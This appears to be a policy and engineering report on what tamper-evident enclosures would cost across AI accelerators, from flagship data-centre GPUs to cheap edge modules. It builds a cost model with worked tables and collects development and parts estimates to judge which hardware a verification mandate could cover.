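# What tamper-evident enclosures cost across expensive and cheap AI accelerators

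## What the enclosure does and which hardware it might protect

A tamper-evident enclosure is a housing that leaves reliable signs of being opened or altered, which an inspector or a remote check can detect. Makers of cryptographic hardware have built secure enclosures for decades, mostly around small processors that hold secret keys. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed putting them around AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A top data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a chip for a smart camera may cost less than a hundred, so a housing that adds a few per cent to the cost of the data-centre chip could cost more than the camera chip.

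### Why verification needs a physical barrier

A government that wanted to limit or monitor AI development would need to know how owners use their accelerators. In one family of proposals, the chip records some property of its work, such as the total number of calculations in a training run, and signs the record with a secret key. The record can be trusted only if nobody else has the key and nobody has changed the circuit that does the recording.

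Most chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). With physical access to the chip, its owner could alter the mechanism, or copy the private key and sign false reports with it. *Part II* of a series on AI hardware security (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's own controllers. A well-designed chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware each time it starts. The attacker swaps in altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check. If the chip has no defence against such glitches, the altered firmware passes.

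In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), a security notice about an older family of programmable chips, AMD tells customers that the chips' confidentiality guarantees do not extend to an attacker who has the device in hand. AMD suggests an enclosure where that risk is high.

Software could in theory do some of this work with no new hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data, but the Institute for Progress, in *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, considers that they still require far too much computation for AI. Confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts a workload inside the processor, is much further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes its central limitation as scale, because the versions for graphics processors (GPUs) did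 not cover work spread over many of them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, largely removes that limitation because, according to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus in the rack, including the links between GPUs. But encrypted links do not protect a chip if an attacker can reach its keys directly, and Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

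The most developed proposal for closing this gap is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a secure enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that checks and signs claims about how the chips are used. The guarantee processor sits between the chips and the outside world and can access all data and instructions that pass between them. It could certify that a training run stayed under an agreed number of operations without revealing the actual number. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chips unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. If anyone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the keys.

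The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the mechanism, lists regulatory uses, such as capping the size of training runs, that depend on all high-performance accelerators carrying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a reason for such broad coverage. Signed certificates cover only the machines that an owner has declared, whereas a tamper-proof chip that blocks forbidden work will also block it in a hidden cluster. The paper also warns that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges.

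### Seals, evidence, response and keys

Devices called "enclosures" work in quite different ways, and the practical difference between them is what each requires to work.

A seal is a tag, film or fastener across a lid or seam that breaks when someone opens it. It raises no alarm, so an inspector has to come and check it. Seals and round-the-clock cameras are standard tools for monitoring nuclear materials, and Petrie and Aarne think both would transfer fairly simply to data centres, which typically have the cameras already. They concede that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do it unnoticed to a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre. Their argument relies on the number of seals an attacker would have to defeat and on the building being guarded, so it is much weaker for accelerators in ten thousand unguarded cameras on lamp posts.

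A tamper-evident enclosure shows tampering across its whole surface rather than at one seam, so drilling or cutting also leaves a mark. It still needs an inspector or a remote check, but probably no battery or self-destruct mechanism, which should make it quicker and simpler to build. However, an owner who does not mind being discovered can break it open and use the chip until somebody intervenes. Petrie and Aarne therefore accept tamper evidence for verifying how owners have used their chips, but ask for stronger protection for guarantees about future use.

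A tamper-responsive enclosure has live sensors that erase keys or disable the device when they detect an intrusion. It might disable the accelerator by discharging capacitors to burn out critical circuits, or by triggering antifuses, microscopic one-time connections built into the chip. Capacitors suit existing boards, but antifuses require the chip designer's help years in advance. The sensors need power even when the device has none, usually from a battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) lists a shorter device lifetime and greater sensitivity to the environment among the battery's drawbacks. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) notes that the protection must also stay on from the moment the device leaves a trusted factory, even if the device runs only a fraction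 of the time. An edge module stored in a warehouse for a year would therefore drain its battery while unused.

Physically unclonable functions, or PUFs, can avoid the need for a battery. A PUF-based enclosure derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in its own wall. When the device powers on, the electronics measure the wall, rebuild the key and unlock the stored data. If someone has drilled through the wall while the device was off, the measurements change and the electronics can't rebuild the correct key. Petrie and Aarne see two limits. First, rebuilding the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so live sensors are still useful. Second, to stop an owner from using a breached accelerator, the key has to lock something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware, and one leaked copy of that firmware would work on every accelerator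 of the same type.

### The parts, from the wall inwards

The outermost working part is the sensing layer, usually a fine conductive mesh. Garb and colleagues describe a PUF envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres, about 0.3 millimetres thick, that wraps around a cased circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 millimetres wide, with insulation between the layers and copper shielding outside them. The electrodes form small capacitors where they cross, and comparing these in pairs yields 128 values that differ between envelopes. A hole 0.3 millimetres across destroys two electrodes.

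Radio is an alternative to the mesh. Antennas inside the housing send out a signal, and a change in its reflections reveals an intruding object. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might replicate or simulate the interior beforehand to learn how the detector reacts.

The measuring electronics sit behind the sensing layer. For the copper envelope, these are a chip about 5 millimetres square and a microcontroller that turns its readings into a key. The microcontroller has to correct for noise and temperature, but a code strong enough to correct the changes caused by a hot day may also correct those caused by a small hole. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a practical PUF of this kind needs at least 459 measured cells, at three bits each, for a standard 128-bit security level. That minimum depends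 on the strength of the key and the share of the wall that an attacker destroys, not on the value of the protected device. If anything, a smaller wall needs more cells, because a hole of a given width removes a larger share of it.

The enclosure must let heat out, and an Nvidia B200, a flagship of the generation before Rubin, dissipates up to 1,200 watts. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it encloses the cooler too, air or liquid must cross it. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam with no straight line of sight to the inside. For liquid, they suggest a closed inner loop that transfers its heat at the boundary. Low-power edge chips produce much less heat, so in this respect cheap hardware is cheaper to enclose.

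Power and data also pass through the enclosure wall. Measuring the power draw of one component is a familiar way to infer secrets, but an attacker cannot isolate that draw when a single feed supplies the whole board, and Maringer and Hiller treat the attack as infeasible. Data that leaves the enclosure needs to be encrypted.

The last component is the guarantee processor, which needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, cryptographic functions, a secure way to accept updates and some computing power of its own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that rechecking the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's capacity. A smaller accelerator would need less rechecking capacity, but nearly the same clock and cryptographic functions. In a server, designers might save money by giving the job to an existing part, such as the network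 interface controller, which handles traffic between machines. A small edge module may have no such part.

Most of this engineering was developed for smart cards, microcontrollers and key-storage modules, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting it to AI hardware may take substantial work. At least one company, TamperSec, develops enclosures specifically for AI hardware, according to a hiring notice by jonathan h.

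### Where to draw the boundary

The security boundary is the surface that the enclosure protects, and designers can draw it almost anywhere. The smallest boundary surrounds a single chip. In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal AI Edge chips with a second die, containing sensors, bonded across the back of the main one. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not boot if anyone removes or tampers with the second die. AMD plans production for the first half of 2028. The copper envelope protects a board. Private Machines sells a protected server, the ENFORCER SRX1, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page lists as certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the top grade of the US standard for cryptographic modules. Larger boundaries could enclose a tray, a rack or a group of racks.

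Some proposals treat the whole building as the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls for an entire data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the accelerators unmodified and tapping every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. This design assumes that someone physically monitors the site so that no traffic bypasses the taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also requires guards and inspections. These schemes replace the cost of many enclosures with the cost of monitoring one site, which is plausible for a data centre but unworkable for hardware scattered across vehicles and shops.

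For true enclosures, the amount of traffic that needs encryption depends on where the boundary sits. Petrie and Aarne give order-of-magnitude estimates for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would use about 11% of the chip's computing power, encrypting the fast links between GPUs about 3%, and encrypting the slower connection to the broader network about 0.5%. Leaving the memory outside the boundary is therefore inefficient, whereas enclosing a whole server or rack leaves mainly the slow connections to encrypt.

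Larger enclosures are also likely to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator. But a single breach exposes more chips, and repairing one accelerator means opening the housing for all of them. If each of 72 accelerators had an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 77%. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would reduce the need to open it for repairs, but would add to its cost.

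The main cost advantage of a wide boundary is that many accelerators can share one set of sensors and electronics. This is possible in a data centre, where the hardware sits together, but not in a robot with only one AI chip.

### Four classes of hardware and one question

AI hardware falls into four rough classes for this purpose. The price bands below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Class | What it is | Example | Rough price |
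|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship accelerator | A top data-centre AI chip or module | Nvidia's Rubin GPU, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Inference card | A cheaper data-centre or workstation card, mainly for running trained models | Nvidia L4 | Two thousand to ten thousand dollars |
| Edge accelerator | A small, low-power chip or module for cameras, robots, vehicles or small computers | AMD Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 | Tens of dollars to a few thousand |
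| Many-chip board | A board or tray that gets its performance from many smaller AI chips | Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, with four chips on a card | Thousands of dollars for a card, far more for a full tray |

Boards with many chips are hard to classify because they resemble a flagship accelerator if one enclosure surrounds the board, but several edge devices if each chip has its own.

A mandate, meaning a legal or treaty requirement that certain hardware carry the enclosure, needs a cutoff somewhere in this range. The natural measure for setting it is the enclosure share, which is the cost of the enclosure per device divided by the price of the device. O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that added security features would not raise the cost of leading-edge chips by a large percentage, because those chips are already so expensive. The share is larger for cheap hardware. The mesh gets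 smaller with the board, but the costs of the measuring chip, the microcontroller and the fixed functions of the guarantee processor fall far less than the price of the device.

Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be a significant burden in typical scenarios, and 5% where regulation required the hardware. They had data centres in mind. A 5% increase would be $1,500 on a $30,000 accelerator, enough for a good deal of engineering, but only $5 on a $100 edge module.

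Cost does not necessarily set the limit of a mandate. A mandate may have no reason to cover cheap hardware, since Petrie and colleagues list among flexHEG's limitations that it could govern only the frontier of AI. But that reason would be weaker if enough cheap chips together could replace flagship accelerators in frontier work. The cost of protecting a small chip could also change. AMD's bonded die builds the barrier into the chip itself, though its intended customers include defence and financial technology, where buyers may pay for security that a camera maker would not. Does the enclosure's share of total cost rise steeply enough, and early enough, as hardware gets cheaper to determine which hardware a mandate could cover?

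The evidence comes from a cost model, engineering estimates, prices of protected devices already on sale, security tests, operating records, market data and the rules themselves. No published study measures the cost across all four classes.

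## A model of how the cost scales

How steeply the enclosure share rises as hardware gets cheaper depends on which costs shrink along with the device. The cost of enclosing one device can be written as a sum:

C = A + B + D/N + rp

A is the cost of the fixed parts. B is the cost of the parts whose cost grows with the protected area, the heat and the data connections. D is the one-time cost of design and certification, and N is the number of devices it is spread across. The last term is a fraction r of the device's price p, and it covers hardware scrapped because of the enclosure, mainly in assembly or after a false alarm.

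The first three terms are ordinary chip accounting. *Mozart* (2025), a framework for designing custom chips from smaller dies, calculates unit cost as the recurring cost plus the one-time cost divided by production volume. The term in r needs more explanation because it can rule out a device at any price.

### What each term does to cheap and expensive hardware

The fixed parts add a smaller percentage to the cost of expensive hardware. If the measuring chip, the microcontroller and the other fixed parts cost $30 in total, they would add 0.1% to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator and 30% to the cost of a $100 module.

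The parts in B are cheaper for small, cool devices with few connections. The copper envelope that Garb and colleagues describe has an area of about 167 square centimetres, though they also mention a variant that covers only the top or the bottom of a board. A module of 5 by 7 centimetres, wrapped on both sides, would need about 70. Heat and data probably matter more than the area of the mesh. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists affordable, scalable tamper protection for leading accelerators as an unsolved problem, partly because cooling and fast links between chips have to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would like the network controller of a data-centre accelerator to encrypt 800 or even 1,600 gigabits per second. A camera module that reports what it has recognised sends out a tiny fraction of that.

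B might not fall smoothly, though. A 10-watt module might lose its heat through the enclosure wall, while a somewhat hotter one needs a vent or heat exchanger, so two devices with similar prices could have quite different values of B.

The term D/N favours whatever sells in large numbers, which may or may not be cheap.

The term rp adds the same percentage to every device with the same r. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) models a similar loss in chip packaging, where makers throw away good chips when the package around them is defective. It finds that this loss becomes a significant part of total cost when the chips are expensive and packaging often fails. In its formula, if a fraction y of packages succeed, the waste per good unit is the cost of the chips times (1/y − 1). An enclosure that ruined one device in 200 during fitting would have y = 99.5% and waste about 0.5% of the device's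 cost.

The cost of ruining 0.5% of devices depends partly on whether they are ruined before or after sale. A device ruined in the factory costs its maker the production cost, which can be far below the price. According to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's notes on its database of chip sales, an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. Ruining one B200 in 200 before sale would therefore cost an average of about $32 per chip made, or 0.1% of the price. In a shortage, when the maker could have sold every chip, the loss on each ruined chip is closer to the full price. If false alarms destroyed the same proportion after sale, buyers would lose the full price of each ruined chip, an average of about $175 per chip sold.

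False alarms can destroy a device. In the installation manual for its 4769 cryptographic card, IBM (2021) warns that the card erases its device key and becomes permanently inoperable if tampering or an accident triggers any of its sensors, or if battery power is removed. With a tamper-evident enclosure, a false alarm brings an inspector and the device survives. The inspector's time costs about the same for a cheap device as for an expensive one, so choosing tamper evidence over tamper response moves some of the cost from r to the fixed cost A, which is good for flagships and bad for cheap modules.

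Lost performance also belongs in r, because a buyer whose accelerator runs 3% slower has in effect lost 3% of its price. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, which alone would be six times the 0.5% used in the examples below. Passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor may slow it further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the size of that slowdown as an open engineering question that the published literature has not yet addressed.

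### The lowest price that qualifies

The first three terms do not depend directly on price, so they can be lumped together as F = A + B + D/N. Dividing the total by p gives the enclosure share:

C/p = F/p + r

Suppose buyers, or the legislators who answer to them, will tolerate a share of at most s. A device then qualifies if F/p + r is no more than s, and rearranging gives the lowest qualifying price:

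lowest p = F/(s − r)

If r is at least s, no device qualifies, however expensive it is, because the percentage losses use up the whole tolerance and leave nothing to pay for the enclosure.

As an illustration, if F = $200 and r = 0.5%, the lowest qualifying price at a tolerance of 5% is $200/0.045, or about $4,400. At 1% it is $200/0.005, or $40,000, which would exclude many flagships. The table adds two variations and uses Petrie and Aarne's tolerances of 1–2% and 5%, plus the 20% they suggest for cases with high-level buy-in.

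| Tolerated share s | F = $200, r = 0.5% | F = $200, r = 1% | F = $50, r = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | No device qualifies | $10,000 |
| 2% | $13,300 | $20,000 | $3,300 |
| 5% | $4,400 | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| 20% | $1,030 | $1,050 | $260 |

Halving F halves the lowest price in every row, so cheaper parts always help. The effect of r depends on the tolerance. Doubling r from 0.5% to 1% barely changes the lowest price at a tolerance of 20%, raises it by about an eighth at 5%, and disqualifies every device at 1%. A government should therefore focus on the cost of parts if it can count on buyers accepting 20%, but first on false alarms and lost speed if it has to stay within 1%.

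These prices are exact cutoffs only if F is the same for every device, but F varies because B depends on size and heat. Suppose a $30,000 flagship needs a $1,000 enclosure and a $300 edge module needs a $40 one. With r at 0.5%, the flagship's share is 3.8% and the module's is 13.8%, even though the module's enclosure costs 25 times less. The module's price is a hundredth of the flagship's, so for the shares to match, its F would also have to be a hundredth, or $10, which is unlikely because parts of F are fixed.

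Whether an enclosure is affordable also depends on which price its cost is compared with. Petrie and Aarne's design goal is to avoid a significant increase in the cost of the whole data centre, which includes much more than accelerators. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. A tolerance of 5% of the server's price is then 6.9% of the GPUs' price, and the lowest qualifying price in the illustrative case drops from $4,400 to about $3,100 per GPU. The effect is much larger for edge hardware built into an expensive product. Enclosing a $1,000 module would cost $205. The module's maker would object to adding more than a fifth to its price, but the buyer of a $40,000 vehicle that contains the module might not notice an increase of 0.5%.

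Freight and tariffs together form the same kind of two-part cost. Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, treat shipping charges as closer to a fixed sum per unit and tariffs as a percentage of the price. If a better good costs $5 and a worse one costs $1, adding $1 for shipping to each cuts the ratio of their prices from five to three, which gives buyers a reason to prefer the better one. A percentage charge alone does not change the ratio. Using 1994 import data for six countries, Hummels and Skiba found that doubling shipping costs raised the average price of the goods, before shipping, by 80–141%, which they attribute to a shift towards higher quality.

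A mandate could have a similar effect on accelerators. With F = $200 and r = 0.5%, a $30,000 device would go from 30 times the cost of a $1,000 device to about 25 times. Some buyers who could use either would switch to the expensive one, and computing power would become a little more concentrated in flagship hardware. The size of that shift is uncertain because some buyers can't switch at any price. Someone who needs a chip for a drone, for example, can't use a data-centre GPU.

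### Long production runs and shared enclosures

Two things can lower F for cheap hardware. One is volume. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2–10 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the upper end is $3 million. Spread over 10,000 units, that is $300 each, which would raise the lowest qualifying price by about $6,700 at a 5% tolerance (with r still at 0.5%). Spread over a million units, it is $3 each and would raise the lowest price by $67.

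Certification also costs less per unit as volume grows, because the fee covers a design rather than each unit. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, charges $16,000–$19,000 to review a full submission under FIPS 140-3, the successor to FIPS 140-2, and up to $4,000 more if the review is difficult. A $19,000 fee comes to $19 per unit over a thousand units and about two cents per unit over a million. The testing laboratories charge separately, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016).

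Cheap hardware doesn't have a general advantage in volume, because flagships also sell in large numbers. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China, and $3 million of design work spread over that many chips is $1 each. The design cost per unit is higher for hardware made in short runs, which includes some edge hardware. A firm that sells a million modules a year in forty different shapes, 25,000 of each, would pay $120 per module if every shape needed its own $3 million design.

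The obvious remedy is one standard housing for all forty, but it would probably raise the cost of the smallest edge modules. Feng and Ma modelled three products built from one, two and four identical chips, with 500,000 units of each. When all three used the same package, the package design cost for the largest product fell by two-thirds. The total cost of the smallest rose by more than 20%, because its package was made for something four times its size.

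The other way to reduce F is to put several chips in one enclosure under one guarantee processor, an option that Petrie and colleagues include in flexHEG. If the shared parts cost A and each chip adds b, then enclosing k chips together costs A/k + b per chip. Suppose A is $150 and b is $50, so that enclosing a single chip costs $200, as before. At a tolerance of 5% and r = 0.5%, the lowest qualifying price per chip falls from about $4,400 for one chip to $1,900 for four and $1,300 for sixteen. It stays above $1,100 however many chips share the enclosure, because each chip still adds $50.

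Boards with many chips benefit most from sharing an enclosure. For four $1,000 chips, the enclosure share is 20.5% if each chip has its own enclosure and 9.25% if all four share one. For a single $1,000 chip in a robot, it stays at 20.5%.

Sharing an enclosure among k chips does not change the average loss per chip from false alarms, provided each enclosure has the same chance of a false alarm whatever its size. Each false alarm disables k chips at once, but there is only one alarm for every k chips. The average loss, and so r, would rise if bigger walls with more sensors gave more false alarms. Spare chips raise r more clearly, because each spare costs as much as a working chip. One idle spare for every 71 working chips adds 1.4% to the cost of each working chip, which would disqualify the whole rack at a tolerance of 1%.

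### Enclosure dollars per H100-equivalent

The enclosure share measures the burden on the buyer of a given device. A government that wants to bring computing power under a mandate may care more about the cost of protecting each unit of it. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by an H100's. If a device provides h H100-equivalents, the second measure of burden is C/h, the enclosure cost in dollars per H100-equivalent.

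C/h is the enclosure share multiplied by p/h, the price of one H100-equivalent of that hardware. The two measures rank devices in the same order if every device offers the same performance per dollar, but performance per dollar varies widely. Epoch AI puts the H20, a cut-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, at 0.32 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and Google's TPU v6e at 5.88 times.

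The order can reverse, for example, between the H20 and the TPU v6e if both have the illustrative enclosure, with F = $200 and r = 0.5%. Epoch AI estimates a price of about $12,200 for the H20 in 2024 and $4,100 for the TPU v6e. Together with the performance figures and an H100 price of $26,000, this implies that an H20 provides about 0.15 H100-equivalents and a TPU v6e about 0.93.

| Chip | Enclosure cost | Enclosure share | Enclosure dollars per H100-equivalent |
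|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $261 | 2.1% | About $1,740 |
| TPU v6e | $221 | 5.4% | About $240 |

Unlike the TPU, the H20 qualifies at a tolerance of 5%. But protecting the same amount of computing power costs about seven times as much with H20s as with TPUs, because it takes about six H20s, each in its own enclosure, to match one TPU.

Some of the difference in enclosure share arises because Nvidia's price includes its profit, while the $4,100 for the TPU is what Google pays its supplier. Epoch AI warns that this makes the TPU's performance per dollar look better than an outside buyer would probably get. If such a buyer paid twice as much, the TPU's enclosure share would fall to 2.9% without any change to the enclosure, while the enclosure cost per H100-equivalent would rise only to about $260. Cost per H100-equivalent is harder to distort because it depends on price only through r.

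The two measures also change at different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. If enclosures for both cost the same and r were negligible, the enclosure share would have fallen 5.5-fold and the enclosure cost per unit of computing power 200-fold.

Small edge modules tend to have high enclosure costs, both as a share of their price and per H100-equivalent. For a $250 module with 0.02 H100-equivalents, an F of only $20 and r at 0.5%, the enclosure share is 8.5%. The cost is about $1,060 per H100-equivalent, because it takes fifty modules, each with its own enclosure, to match the theoretical peak operations of one H100. This comparison understates the modules' disadvantage, since real performance also depends on memory and on the links between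 chips. Fifty modules would be a poor substitute for an H100 in training a large model.

### What the model needs from measurement

The formula can't place the cutoff without a real value for F. At a tolerance of 5% and r = 0.5%, an F of $50 puts the cutoff at $1,100, so practically all inference cards and some edge modules qualify. An F of $1,000 raises it to $22,000, and little besides flagships qualifies. So far engineers have estimated only parts of F, mainly for data-centre hardware.

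Evidence about r has to come from devices in use, and a low r in one setting may not carry over to another. A sensor that almost never gives false alarms in a cooled server hall might give them regularly in a hot delivery van.

The inputs may also depend on each other. Suppose a maker halves F to $100 by using cheaper sensors, which raise r from 0.5% to 2%. At a tolerance of 5%, the lowest qualifying price falls from $4,400 to $3,300. At a tolerance of 2%, the lowest qualifying price was $13,300, but now no device qualifies at any price. Detecting such a trade-off would require testing the same enclosure for both cost and false alarms.

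The formula also leaves out security. With a $5 seal and the same r, a $111 module would qualify at a tolerance of 5%, but the seal would not stop an owner with private access to the module, a sharp knife and plenty of time before the next inspection.

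## Engineering estimates for data-centre AI hardware

No engineer seems to have published a measured cost for a tamper-evident enclosure around an AI accelerator. For data-centre hardware, researchers have published a guess that buyers would accept up to 1–2% in extra cost, and an estimate that the parts for one particular design would cost 0.1–0.5%. They have also published some estimates of development work and one calculation of what it would cost to replace the chips instead.

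### How much extra cost developers might accept

The tolerances in the cost model (1–2% typically, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level support) come from an April 2025 footnote by Petrie and Aarne, who call the figures a rough guess and cite no survey or purchasing data.

These figures are allowances, so they would stay the same even if enclosures cost ten times as much as expected. They also have to cover the whole flexHEG system, including the guarantee processor and the encryption hardware, which leaves only part of the allowance for the enclosure. The range from 1% to 20% reflects politics more than engineering, since the same enclosure could be too expensive for a voluntary scheme but easily affordable under a treaty that heads of government wanted.

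### Development budgets

The estimate of 2–10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods is for a modest product. Petrie and Aarne want a best-effort design that operators could fit to accelerators in existing data centres within one to three years, which rules out most unproven technology. The team would study how data centres handle maintenance, survey seals, locks and camera systems, test the most promising under realistic conditions and ideally hire outsiders to attack the result. Advancing the state of the art in hardware security would take more work.

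Petrie and Aarne assume that an attacker facing tamper evidence wants to escape detection. In their mildest scenario, the attacker is an AI company evading domestic rules. The company can involve only a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers, and it can tamper only with as many accelerators as it could plausibly report as lost. In their treaty-verification scenario, the attacker is a state with perhaps hundreds of specialists. The state may also have helped design the enclosure, and could have left it vulnerable to, say, a particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne give one labour estimate across these scenarios and describe its aim as a minimal level of tamper evidence, so a design that could withstand the state might well take longer.

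Even so, the enclosure accounts for little of the work in their programme:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing chips | 12–44 |
| Language and tools for recording what the accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Automated checks on those records | 4 for basic checks, at least 10 more for sophisticated ones |

The total labour estimate is 42 person-years at the low end and at least 92 at the high end, with the enclosure accounting for roughly 5–11%. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed in the cost model, the labour costs about $13 million to $28 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. The upper end presumably allows for making and testing chips, integrating the parts and dealing with unexpected difficulties.

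The Institute for Progress proposes a three-year programme of around $30 million for an anti-tamper enclosure and guarantee processor. The money would pay for a prototype that works in a realistic environment, which industry would then develop into a product. The figure is well within Petrie and Aarne's range but doesn't independently support it, because the essay and the flexHEG reports share an author.

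These sums are small per chip for anything that sells in the millions. Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, and $100 million spread across them is about $33 each, or 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Buyers might pay less than that under the publicly backed programme with open specifications that the Institute for Progress wants, because device prices would then exclude much of D, the one-time design cost in the formula. Each manufacturer would still have to fit the design to its own boards and cooling.

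Estimated development times are also fairly short. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. They assumed that the attackers would be well-resourced states. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years until deployment if integration is straightforward. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built the mechanism into a new generation of chips.

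### A prototype for under $5,000

The earliest dollar figure for a physical unit comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which reports an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The rest of the unit would therefore cost less than $2,500.

That ceiling is a poor guide to the cost of a finished product. Volume production would make the parts cheaper, but the prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements, and meeting them would cost more. If the other parts cost $2,500 in production, they would add about 8% to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator, exceeding a 5% tolerance.

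Petrie and colleagues gave no cost figure for production hardware. They considered an enclosure around a single accelerator and its memory that could resist a state, or at least make each break-in too expensive to be worthwhile. They thought manufacturers could probably make the guarantee processor cheaply relative to the accelerator. They also saw no major reason to expect a high cost per enclosure, though they said this would depend on the design.

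### Parts for a shielded group of eight racks

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post of 29 May based on a three-week research sprint, contains the only published parts estimate for a data centre. In its scenario, inspectors leave the accelerators alone and tap the optical cables that connect them to the outside world. The owner, possibly a state, might try to smuggle data past the taps by radio, sound, the power supply or the cooling water, using transmitters hidden inside the servers. The author assumes that the owner will exploit any gap but would find being caught even once unacceptable.

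The example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around eight Nvidia NVL72 racks. Inside it, jammers produce radio noise and antennas monitor for unexpected signals. Each power cable has a filter. The coolant falls through open air in a transparent tank, which breaks the column of water that could carry sound. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

The author puts the parts at about $35,000 to $150,000, assuming production for AI clusters worldwide. At $4 million per rack, the eight racks cost $32 million, so the parts add roughly 0.1–0.5%. The eight racks hold 8 × 72 = 576 GPUs, which gives a cost per GPU of:

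- low end: $35,000 / 576 ≈ $61
- high end: $150,000 / 576 ≈ $260

The design can be this cheap because it tolerates a small leak of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, it would take more than three years to copy out a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. The author relates the leak to the hardware through the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate C of a channel with bandwidth B and a given ratio of signal to noise:

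C = B × log₂(1 + signal/noise)

Limiting a radio channel with one gigahertz of bandwidth to one kilobit per second requires a hidden signal about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, or less than a millionth of its power. The metal weakens the signal and the jammer strengthens the noise, so neither has to produce the full difference alone. MIRI cites existing shielded enclosures that achieve 100 decibels on their own, but racks need large openings for air, power and fibre, which would make that level difficult to reach.

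The raw steel for the whole skin costs $310–445, less than a dollar per GPU, though cutting and assembling it costs more. Power filters will probably make up most of the total cost. A filter has to let the mains current through at about 60 hertz, and commercial models also pass signals at up to several kilohertz. If 10 kilohertz gets through and the hidden signal is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10 kilobits per second. The 64 cables for the eight racks could then carry 640 kilobits per second in total, more than a hundred times the tolerated leak. Each cable therefore also needs a device that injects noise and monitors for hidden signals.

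Vendors now make such filters mostly to order and by hand. The author found it difficult to estimate the cost of mass production, so the top of the range is more than four times the bottom. If filters account for the entire $115,000 difference, the uncertainty is about $1,800 per cable.

### Why $61–260 is not the price of enclosing one GPU

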